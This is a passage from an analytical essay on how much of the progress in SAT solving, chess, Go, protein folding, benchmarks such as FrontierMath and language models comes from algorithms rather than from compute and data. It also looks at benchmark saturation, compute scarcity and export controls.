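Saturation hides gains from both compute and algorithms, and its effect on their shares depends on how far the old system was below the maximum score. Suppose that more compute alone would add 40 points, and better algorithms alone would add 20. If the benchmark has room for all 60 points, the algorithmic share is 33%. If the old system is only 40 points below the maximum, Shapley values give algorithms 25%, because compute alone could have closed the gap. If the old system is only 20 points below, either one could have closed the gap alone, so each gets 50%.

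Fichte and colleagues had to choose problems of suitable difficulty for their time-leap test. A modern solver finished almost all of the 241 problems from a 1992–1993 challenge in under a second each, so those problems were too easy to distinguish good solvers from better ones. The 1999 computer couldn't handle the largest recent problems either, so the researchers used 200 that others had sampled by difficulty from contests held in 2009 and 2012. Their even split between hardware and software therefore applies to problems of intermediate age and difficulty.

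Saturation is common even among new language benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model on each of 60 benchmarks with the gap that chance could produce. By this measure, 29 were highly saturated. The proportion rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions stayed useful for longer because they can detect smaller differences between models. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

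### Fields with long records

Long records exist only for problems that stayed interesting for decades. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argued that this makes chess a poor guide to other fields. The commenter wrote that an unusually long history implies unusually slow progress, and that chess engines improved by accumulating small tricks. In other fields, a single paper might cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude, leaving no long series to study.

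If so, data from fields with long records would understate the role of algorithms. But the commenter also mentioned problems at the opposite extreme, which programmers have known how to solve since the early days of computing and where almost all later gains came from hardware. Few people would hold yearly contests for such problems. Nearly half of textbook algorithm families have improved little or not at all. Studying only fields with long records probably leaves out both extremes, which would make fields look more alike than they are.

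Christiano replied that very few such sudden breakthroughs had come in problems people already cared about. He thought it mattered more that chess has kept one measure of strength, while image classification has moved on to harder and harder tasks. A constant measure makes the chess data cleaner but doesn't make chess less typical. The two sides disagree partly about how common large breakthroughs are, and neither offered a count.

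### Problems chosen afterwards

Grace had two kinds of SAT data. One came from competitions, whose organisers chose the problems before anyone knew how the new solvers would do. The other came from the researcher João Marques-Silva, who picked problems to illustrate how quickly solvers had improved. The shares below assume that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

| Problems | Period | Fall in solving time per year | Algorithmic share |
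|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions, Grace's summary | 2007–2011 | 5–15% (gain in performance) | 12–29% |
| Competitions, industrial and handcrafted | 2007–2011 | 19% | 38% |
| Competitions, quicker random problems | 2007–2011 | 12% | 27% |
| Competitions, slower random problems | 2007–2011 | 29% | 50% |
| Picked afterwards, ssa2670-136 | 1994–2001 | 66% | 68–76% |
| Picked afterwards, bf1355-638 | 1994–2001 | 82% | 80–83% |

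Grace's summary doesn't match the study's tables, which show faster progress in the competitions. The share for the two problems picked afterwards is a range because nobody recorded whether the later times came from faster machines.

Timing explains part of the gap between the two series. The earlier period includes the introduction of clause learning, and the time to solve bf1355-638 fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. In a later comparison, also by Marques-Silva, a 2008 solver was slower than a 2003 one on four of the six problems that both could finish. So even problems chosen to illustrate progress showed little of it in some years.

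The competition figures may also be too low. Grace could compare only problems that appeared in more than one contest, and noted that organisers might reuse the ones they expected to stay at a certain level of difficulty. That would exclude some of the problems on which solvers improved most.

A newer experiment suggests that the choice of problems affects how much progress researchers measure, but not whether they find any. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran competition winners from 2002 to 2022, and a few older solvers, on the same hardware. They used six sets of competition problems dating from 2002 to 2022. Newer solvers generally solved more problems on every set, including the old ones. The results on old sets matter because another researcher had suggested that recent competitions choose problems in a way that favours newer solvers. Biere and colleagues point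 out that they have a stake in the result, since all of them compete in or help run these contests.

### Methods tuned to one test

If developers tune a program to a particular test, a study based on that test will count the tuning as algorithmic progress, even if it helps nowhere else. SAT developers routinely try new ideas on past competition problems. The 2022 winner was built on the 2021 winner and beat it on the 2021 problems. But on the 2022 problems, which neither solver's developers had seen, Biere and colleagues' plot lists the 2021 winner first.

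The gains have only partly carried over to related tasks. One study that Biere and colleagues cite tested the winners from 2016 to 2020 on MaxSAT, where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible when no solution satisfies them all. The winners were no better than MiniSat, a much older solver, except on two families of problems. In another study, a recent solver beat MiniSat by a large margin on a task that also requires many related SAT calls.

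Grace thought that tuning to known problems had little effect in the competitions, because solvers improved more on random problems, which are new every time. The table only partly supports this. Solvers improved faster on the random problems that took longer to solve than on the reused industrial and handcrafted problems, but they improved more slowly on the random problems that took less time.

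### Fourteen months of FrontierMath

Some AI benchmarks now saturate before anyone can collect a useful series of scores. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, AI had solved every one at least once, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026).

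| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Revised |

Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives the first score as 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. Most other leading models scored zero.

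These scores can't support a split between compute and algorithms. At the usual growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, training compute rose only about fivefold in those 14 months, compared with a million-fold over the nine years of the language-model estimate. Older models all score zero, so nobody can tell how much extra compute they would have needed. The test also changed in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 of the original 50 problems as corrected and 7 as removed. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% may come from these fixes rather than from compute or algorithms.

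There is little sign that tuning to the problems explains the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4. Yet Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch AI had held back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the held-back ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

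The cycle is already starting again on harder tests. GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of the 68 problems in a newer part of FrontierMath, which requires formal proofs of open questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

One remedy is to combine many short-lived benchmarks into a single long series. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins 41 of them, using the method that Ho and colleagues developed for their scale of 38 tests. It works much like Elo ratings, with benchmarks in the place of opponents:

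score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is again the S-shaped logistic function. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. A program finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable ratings if other models link their tests.

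The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This is roughly true, but a single number hides some differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall ratings of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but on software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. An algorithmic share based on the overall index would therefore average over skills that may have improved for different reasons.

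The formula also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that this assumption, not the data, determines the distances between models. Other curves can fit the scores equally well, and using one would barely change the order of the models but could change the distances between them.

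The algorithmic share depends on the distances between models on the capability scale. Ho and colleagues measured the effect of compute on Meta's Llama models, but they measured the yearly rate of progress on the most capable models, which are higher up the scale. Compute accounts for 0.253 of the 0.55 units those models gained each year, which puts the algorithmic share at 54%. Stretching the whole scale evenly would not change this share, because it is a ratio, but stretching the upper part more than the lower part would.

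If the formula compresses the top of the scale, so that the true gain there is 1.5 times as large in the units that apply to the Llama models, the total gain becomes 0.825. Compute still accounts for 0.253, so the algorithmic share rises to 69%. If the formula instead stretches the top by the same factor, the algorithmic share falls to 31%.

Combining benchmarks into one index doesn't remove the effects of tuning or selection. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated, and people usually design such tests around what current models can almost do. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular tests and may publish only their best scores, and it runs its own evaluations to reduce the effect of selective reporting. The index can be used to track progress for longer than any one benchmark lasts, but it can't yet give a precise estimate of the share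 due to algorithms.

### How much of the difference between fields could this explain?

Measured against hardware alone, the algorithmic share ranges from 42% to 76% across planning problems, image classification and language models. It can vary by about as much within one field. In mixed-integer programming, the share rises from 57% to as much as 75% when the average includes problems that the old solvers couldn't finish. The two SAT series differ by even more, although they cover different years.

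Benchmark choice could account for the whole gap between linear programming, at 42%, and language models, at 76%. The linear-programming figure leaves out problems that the old solvers couldn't finish, which probably lowers it. Developers of language models may have tuned their methods to the standard texts used to measure perplexity, which would raise the language-model share.

Some differences between problems are real. The trillion-fold gain in finding the largest sum in a list of a million numbers was calculated by counting steps, so it doesn't depend on a benchmark.

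A better test would run old and new methods on several problem sets of different ages, with both small and large amounts of compute. If the share varied as much between sets within a field as it does between fields, benchmark choice would be enough to explain the published differences.

For SAT, most of the data already exist. Biere and colleagues published log files from their runs, which allowed up to 5,000 seconds per problem. The problems a solver finished within 50 seconds are roughly those it would have finished in 5,000 seconds on a computer 100 times slower, ignoring differences in memory. Researchers could therefore estimate a separate share for each of the six sets without rerunning any solver. For language models, they could estimate the effect of compute on each benchmark separately, using models that share a training recipe, and compare the resulting shares.

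## Does a high algorithmic share mean that compute was scarce?

A high algorithmic share can simply mean that compute grew slowly. The share alone can't show whether researchers were short of compute, because a shortage could raise or lower it.

### The share depends on growth

In the simple model, the algorithmic share for a typical year is

algorithmic share = g_A / (g_A + g_C)

Here g_A is the logarithm of the factor by which algorithms improve in a year, and g_C is the logarithm of the factor by which compute grows. If algorithms improve threefold a year and compute grows 4.1-fold, as training compute has for notable language models, the algorithmic share is 44%. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the share is 77%, even though algorithms improve at the same rate.

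The amount of compute doesn't appear in the formula. A laboratory with a thousandth of its rival's compute would have the same share if its compute and algorithms grew at the same rates as the rival's.

The algorithmic share for language models could soon rise if growth in training compute slows. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If training compute grew at that rate while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the algorithmic share would rise from 44% to 55%. The largest developers may not slow that much, since in late 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

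A field can also have little compute without being short of it. Andrej Karpathy recalled that around 2011 he wouldn't have been sure what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because AI mainly lacked good ideas (quoted in Willison, 2024). By 2024, even though compute had grown enormously, he would have known exactly how to use a computer ten times bigger and would then have asked for more.

### How well does compute growth predict the shares?

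The table converts gains from earlier sections into average yearly factors. The ranges for chess and Go come from the two versions of Thompson and colleagues' regression, with and without the check for shared trends.

| Field | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, 2001–2020 | 1.16-fold | 1.12-fold | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming, 2001–2020 | 1.16-fold | 1.22-fold | 57% |
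| Chess, Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 1.30-fold | 1.54-fold | 63% |
| Chess, all leading engines, 1957–2019 | 1.38-fold | No direct figure | 10–65% |
| Linear programming, 1988–2004 | 1.59-fold | 1.66-fold | 52% |
| Chess, Crafty, 1995–2010 | 1.59-fold | 1.23-fold | 31% |
| Go, from 1990 | 2-fold | No direct figure | 12–26% |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 4.1-fold | 2.7-fold | 41% |

The algorithmic shares don't fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, as they would if algorithms improved at the same rate in every domain. Recent linear programming and language models have almost the same share, although compute grew by 16% a year for linear programming and more than quadrupled every year for language models. If algorithms for linear programming had improved as fast as those for language models, their share would have been 87%.

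Compute growth explains differences in algorithmic share better within a single field than across fields. If hardware had improved only as fast for Crafty as it later did for Stockfish, and Crafty's software had improved at its actual rate, Crafty's algorithmic share would have been 44% instead of 31%. Slower hardware growth accounts for a little under half of the difference between the two engines' shares, and faster software progress accounts for the rest. Differences in the growth of compute and data also explain most of the variation in shares in image classification.

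The planning rows include only the compute growth that came from faster machines, so they aren't strictly comparable with the language-model row. Even so, algorithms improved much faster in the field where compute grew fastest, and the formula can't explain why.

### Why do hardware and algorithms advance together?

Robin Hanson, an economist, asked this question after reading an early draft of Grace's study. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson (2013) found the similarity odd because large companies develop chips in a highly coordinated way, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy from one another. The post quotes total gains for three problems, which correspond to these yearly rates:

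| Problem | Period | Hardware gain per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear equations | 25 years | 1.45-fold | 1.74-fold | 60% |
| Production planning | 15 years | 1.58-fold | 2.04-fold | 61% |
| Simulating many bodies that attract each other | 30 years | 1.71-fold | 2.15-fold | 59% |

These are showcase examples of software progress, so their algorithmic shares are probably higher than usual. But the algorithmic gain rises with the hardware gain, which keeps the algorithmic share nearly constant.

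Hanson considered several common causes. Digital technologies might naturally improve quickly, although many haven't. Better programming tools might help both chip designers and algorithm designers, or new algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible. Hanson thought the best explanation was that researchers always have plenty of decent ideas but need faster hardware to explore them. A later addition to the post suggests that hardware could also drive algorithms because people may already know better methods that have too much overhead to be worth using on small machines.

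Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* takes up the same puzzle and lists three sources of algorithmic progress:

1. Theoretical insights that people can adopt quickly.
2. Insights that people can adopt only once hardware is fast enough, because the methods work poorly at small scale.
3. Experiments with new algorithms, which may need a lot of compute.

Unlike theoretical insights, the other two sources of algorithmic progress give a reason to expect algorithms to keep pace with hardware, because hardware growth would then also drive algorithmic progress. Epoch AI accepts this conclusion only tentatively.

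If hardware progress drives algorithmic progress, algorithms should improve more slowly when hardware does. The two periods for linear programming fit this prediction well, since the yearly hardware gain fell from 59% to 16% and the yearly algorithmic gain from 66% to 12%. This evidence is weak, though, because the two studies used different test problems and the field may have run out of large improvements. Chess does not fit the prediction, because hardware improved more slowly in Stockfish's period than in Crafty's, yet software improved more than twice as fast. Stockfish's larger group of developers may explain this, which would mean that people can drive algorithmic progress even when hardware progress slows.

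### Does a shortage speed up algorithmic progress or slow it down?

On one view, researchers who are short of compute look for efficiency, so ideas substitute for compute. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller, for example, argue in CSET's *DeepSeek's release of an open-weight frontier AI model* that US limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek towards better memory management and synthetic data. Small budgets may also encourage bolder experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a failed attempt at a risky new design costs far more when the training run is many times larger.

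Developers with plenty of compute also have an incentive to be efficient. A method that halves the cost of training saves $50 million on a $100 million run, but $500,000 on a $1 million run. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) rejects the claim that export controls backfire by forcing efficiency, partly because leading US companies also constantly optimise within their own budgets.

The opposite view is that compute and ideas are complements, because researchers need compute to find new methods, test them and benefit from them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures part of this need by estimating the compute used for experiments in the original papers on 36 pretraining innovations, all used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount, this compute grew 2.53-fold a year (95%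 interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

The compute requirements were still modest. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits like these alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

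But half of the innovations needn't produce half of the progress. The count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, and it leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scales. Discovering a method can also take far less compute than benefiting from it. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a machine with eight chips. Notable models in 2023 used about 300 times as much, and most of the transformer's estimated advantage appears only at that scale.

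A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* guesses that, with the same researchers, five times less compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. A threefold yearly gain would become 1.7-fold. If a laboratory's training compute still grew 4.1-fold a year, the algorithmic share of its progress would fall from 44% to 28%. So a compute shortage can lower the algorithmic share if compute and ideas are complements. The drop might not last, because a one-time cut reduces the amount of compute but not necessarily its growth rate.

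Researchers haven't settled which view is more accurate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an attempt to estimate how well compute and researchers substitute for each other, based on changes in their relative prices, and calls its findings inconclusive. The answer may also change as AI systems do more of the research. The same commenter expects a fivefold cut in compute to slow fully automated research about 3.5-fold, because both the researchers and their experiments would then run on compute.

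### Methods developed for growing compute

Scale-dependent methods make the share harder to interpret because they let compute growth raise g_A. On Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.39. Measured against the LSTM, algorithmic progress is then

g_A = n + 0.39 × g_C

where n is progress that doesn't depend on scale. The table assumes that n corresponds to a 1.5-fold gain a year, which is about what small experiments have found.

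| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithmic share | Growth of effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 2.6-fold | 40% | 10.7-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 61% | 2.4-fold |
| None | 1.5-fold | 100% | 1.5-fold |

As compute growth slows, the algorithmic share rises even though algorithmic progress also slows. A field whose compute had stopped growing would have the highest possible algorithmic share and the slowest progress in the table.

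The table also depends on the assumption that researchers would keep working on the same kinds of methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* questions this in an appendix. It suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large scale because compute was growing, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' results are usually read to mean that large gains need large compute.

The appendix illustrates this with an imaginary world in which people know exactly which designs would lead to superintelligence but have too little compute to use them efficiently. Such a world is unlikely, because researchers short of compute would have had no incentive to look for those designs and no way to check that they worked. If they faced a lasting limit on compute, they might instead look for methods that get more out of small training runs. Economists call this directed technical change,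 where the direction of research depends on which resources are plentiful.

Both explanations fit the history of language models, but they lead to different forecasts. If researchers found methods that favour scale because few other methods exist, a halt in compute growth would leave only n, which is 1.5-fold a year in the example. If they found such methods because they were looking for them, a halt would redirect their efforts and n might rise. Past data can't show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period and nobody saw what the same researchers would have done otherwise.

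Small training runs may have had room for faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, well above the 1.5-fold rate. But training time also depends on how well a program uses its chips, and people may have tuned their methods to this one target.

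### Laboratories with fewer chips

Export controls provide a rough natural experiment because they limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips. The chief executive of DeepSeek, the best-known case, said that the problem had never been money but bans on shipments of advanced chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips and performed no better.

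Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the saving in compute at tenfold and presents it as an example of a familiar pattern, in which models become three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate a tenfold saving would take about two years, yet the two models came out only about five months apart. Part of the difference arises because the comparison is with Llama, for which Meta hadn't used a mixture-of-experts design, although Google researchers had published such designs years earlier. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek quicker to adopt and refine an existing idea, but one company's success can't show what it would have done with more chips.

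In a broader study, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted papers on topics such as compressing models, saving memory and training efficiently. After the US restricted chip exports in October 2022, the number from Chinese institutions rose relative to the number from American ones. But these were raw counts, and China's overall output of AI papers was growing quickly. The rise therefore doesn't establish that Chinese researchers put a larger share of their effort into efficiency, or that efficiency improved faster as a result.

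The capability gap is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. If scarcity had greatly improved efficiency, the gap should have narrowed, unless the difference in compute was growing at the same time. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* that Chinese developers were catching up by September 2026. US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing so by training on American models, though analysts thought that wasn't the only explanation.

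Training on a rival's outputs can make a laboratory look much more inventive than it is. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that this could reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold. If we count only the copying laboratory's own compute, we would attribute the saving to algorithms, even though it depends on the large amount of compute the rival had already used.

Academic groups work with far less compute, but they provide even less evidence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* mentions that these groups to some extent develop methods suited to small training runs, but it does not measure how fast those methods improve.

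Smaller companies' spending also fits the view that developing new ideas takes compute. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, while the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million in the periods studied. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Even with budgets less than a twentieth of OpenAI's, the two Chinese companies spent over three-quarters of their compute budgets on experiments and other work besides the final run.

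## Does the supply of data decide what more compute can buy?

Data supply limits how much a given method can gain from extra compute, but it is a poor predictor of the share of progress that comes from algorithms. A model trained on a fixed dataset improves less and less as its developer adds compute, until only new data or a better method helps. Yet algorithms have also brought large gains in Go, where programs can generate as many games as their compute allows, and in linear programming, which needs no training data.

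### The floor under a fixed dataset

The loss formula for language models, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), shows where compute stops helping. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original constants fitted the data badly and estimated new ones:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens and uses each one once. The data term is then 0.197 for any model size, so the loss can't fall below 1.817 + 0.197, or about 2.015. The table compares this developer with one who can always get more text and divides compute optimally between model size and data. The last column is for a hypothetical method that makes each of the 100 billion tokens as useful as two.

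| Training compute (operations) | Loss with 100 billion tokens | Loss with enough text | Compute-equivalent gain from the imaginary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^20 | 2.372 | 2.352 | 1.5-fold |
| 6 × 10^21 | 2.175 | 2.172 | 2.5-fold |
| 6 × 10^22 | 2.087 | 2.053 | 15-fold |
| 6 × 10^23 | 2.047 | 1.973 | Infinite |
| Unlimited | 2.015 | 1.817 | – |

In the fourth row, the imaginary method reaches a loss of 2.003, which the old method can't match with any amount of compute. Someone studying models of that size would attribute all of the progress to algorithms, even though the same method saves only a third of the compute for the smallest models.

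Developers can also train on the same text several times. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), experiments in 2023 found that up to four passes were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes faded quickly. Even if four passes were exactly as good as 400 billion new tokens, the floor in the example would fall only to 1.936.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested what unlimited compute could do with only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training methods, too many passes over the text or too large a model made the loss rise again, because the model memorised its training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

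They then increased weight decay, a penalty that discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Loss now kept falling as models grew, towards a fitted limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered this limit to 3.34, or to 3.27 with settings chosen for averaging. The ordinary method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much data to match an unlimited number of averaged models of unlimited size.

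These limits are extrapolations from a tiny dataset, although Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist with more data. In their experiments, extra compute became useful again once the training method could use it. The improvement is therefore hard to divide between compute and the method, since neither would have achieved much alone.

The problem will grow if recent trends continue. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples each year. At these rates, text would grow by about a third over ten years and compute about a million-fold.

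### Protein structures and sequences

AlphaFold 2 learned from measured structures, which laboratories produce slowly. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists how many were in the Protein Data Bank, their public archive, at the end of each year.

| Year | Structures available | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13,583 | – |
| 2010 | 69,486 | 18% |
| 2020 | 172,815 | 10% |
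| 2025 | 245,392 | 7% |

The Protein Data Bank passed 260,000 structures in 2026, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*. Its total grew by less than 30% between 2015 and 2018, the last year of structures used to train AlphaFold 2. In Thompson and colleagues' figures, training compute rose about 29,000-fold between the 2015 system and AlphaFold 2.

Databases of protein sequences grow much faster, because reading a sequence is cheap. The BFD database that AlphaFold 2 used had 2.2 billion sequences. *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust* (Buchfink, Barbé and colleagues, 2026) grouped 19 billion sequences into families and found 5.5 times as many families with at least three members as BFD contains.

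However, the size of a database isn't always a good measure of how much useful data it holds. According to *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026), curators have been deliberately shrinking UniProtKB, a major annotated database. By January 2026, they had moved about 126 million entries to an archive and marked 59 million of the remaining 200 million for removal, mainly to reduce redundancy.

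Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, but that having more than about 100 added little. A larger database is therefore most useful for proteins with few known relatives.

DeepMind also used sequences without known structures to make extra training examples, a technique called self-distillation:

1. It trained a network on measured structures.
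2. The network predicted structures for 355,993 other sequences.
3. DeepMind kept the predictions in which the network was most confident.
4. It trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures.

During the second training run, DeepMind gave the network cropped proteins and only part of each alignment, so it couldn't easily repeat the earlier predictions. Self-distillation considerably improved accuracy and was far quicker than measuring structures in a laboratory. AlphaFold 2's later public code takes about a minute to predict the structure of a medium-sized protein. At that speed, one graphics chip could make that many predictions in about eight months, not counting database searches.

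But predicted structures can't fully replace measured ones. The AlphaFold database holds predictions for over 214 million sequences (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*). That is nearly 900 times the number of measured structures, but a network trained on the predictions could also learn their mistakes.

### Games that make their own data

Go programs can avoid the shortage of human games by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules and began by playing random moves. Its network guided a search for good moves, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network played the next games.

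Wu (2019) estimates in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that AlphaZero's main Go run used the equivalent of one TPU chip running for about 41 years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, used the equivalent of one graphics chip running for about 74 years. Wu's program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF after 1.4 chip-years on the same type of graphics chip, roughly 50 times less compute than ELF used.

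Wu removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in shorter runs and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Predict the final score and who will control each point on the board | 1.65-fold |
| Let the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60-fold |
| Add Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55-fold |
| Search deeply on some turns and quickly on the rest | 1.37-fold |
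| Predict the opponent's next move | 1.30-fold |
| Try unusual moves, but leave the bad ones out of the training target | 1.25-fold |

These gains multiply to 9.1-fold. Wu thinks this is too low, because several of the gains were still growing when the short runs ended. Differences in engineering may explain some of the rest.

Several of the improvements made each game more useful for training. A whole game provides only one noisy result, so Wu describes this part of training as highly data-limited, even though a program can always play another game. Training the network to predict who controls each point helps locate its errors on the board. Searching quickly on most turns lets the program finish more games with the same compute. Because each self-play game uses compute, a method that needs fewer games also needs less compute.

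More compute also kept improving KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later networks, trained for over 15,000 chip-days instead of 513, were stronger still. Even 15,000 chip-days is only a little over half of what ELF used.

KataGo's methods might not save as much compute in other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which took KataGo as its closest model, points out that Go may benefit more from completing extra games, while chess may benefit more from searching more positions.

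### Problems that need no training data

Scarce data is not the only thing that can limit what more compute achieves. A linear-programming solver needs no data beyond the problem it is solving, yet better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress in the field as faster hardware. Extra compute also stopped helping old mixed-integer solvers on problems where the search grew too large.

### Language models after web text

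Language-model developers have three main ways to turn compute into training data. They can have a model write synthetic text, distil a large model into a smaller one, or use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In the last case, the model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks resembles self-play in Go because both have an external check on which attempts succeeded. A test suite can reject faulty code, just as the rules of Go determine who won. Synthetic text has no such check unless developers add one, so it can repeat the errors of the model that wrote it. But language models need a supply of problems and ways to check the answers, while Go needs only one set of rules. People still write many of these problems and checks, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic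 spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments.

Distillation can make algorithms look better than they are. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger BERT's ability with 3% of BERT's training compute. But DistilBERT was distilled from BERT, so training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

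Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that better data accounts for a large part of what researchers call algorithmic progress in language models. Developers have moved from training on mostly unfiltered web pages to carefully chosen and synthetic text aimed at the skills they test. Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Companies that supply expert-written training examples also earn around $1 billion a year each, which suggests that the examples help.

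Millidge offered no measurements but suggested training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han later ran a small version of this experiment. At 10^19 operations, changing only the data from the 2019 collection to the 2025 one brought a 12-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold from changing only the training recipe.

The separate gains from data and training methods multiply to 44-fold, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han report for both changes together implies only about 15-fold over six years, so the gains overlap. Data accounts for about 72% of the joint gain if we average its contribution, on a logarithmic scale, over the two orders in which the changes could be made. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, compute then accounts for about 76% of the total improvement, data for 17% and training methods for 7%.

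The result may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need well-chosen data because their capacity is limited, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. The tests, all in English, also suited some collections better than others. The Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code and patents, did worse than an older set of web pages.

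Gundlach thinks better use of data matters more than better data. A modern copy of the largest GPT-2 model matched the original on one test using less than a third of the training tokens. But OpenAI had probably trained the original on the same text about ten times, while the copy used new text throughout. Gundlach guesses that better data alone produced a 2- to 4-fold gain over that period, but finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialised tests.

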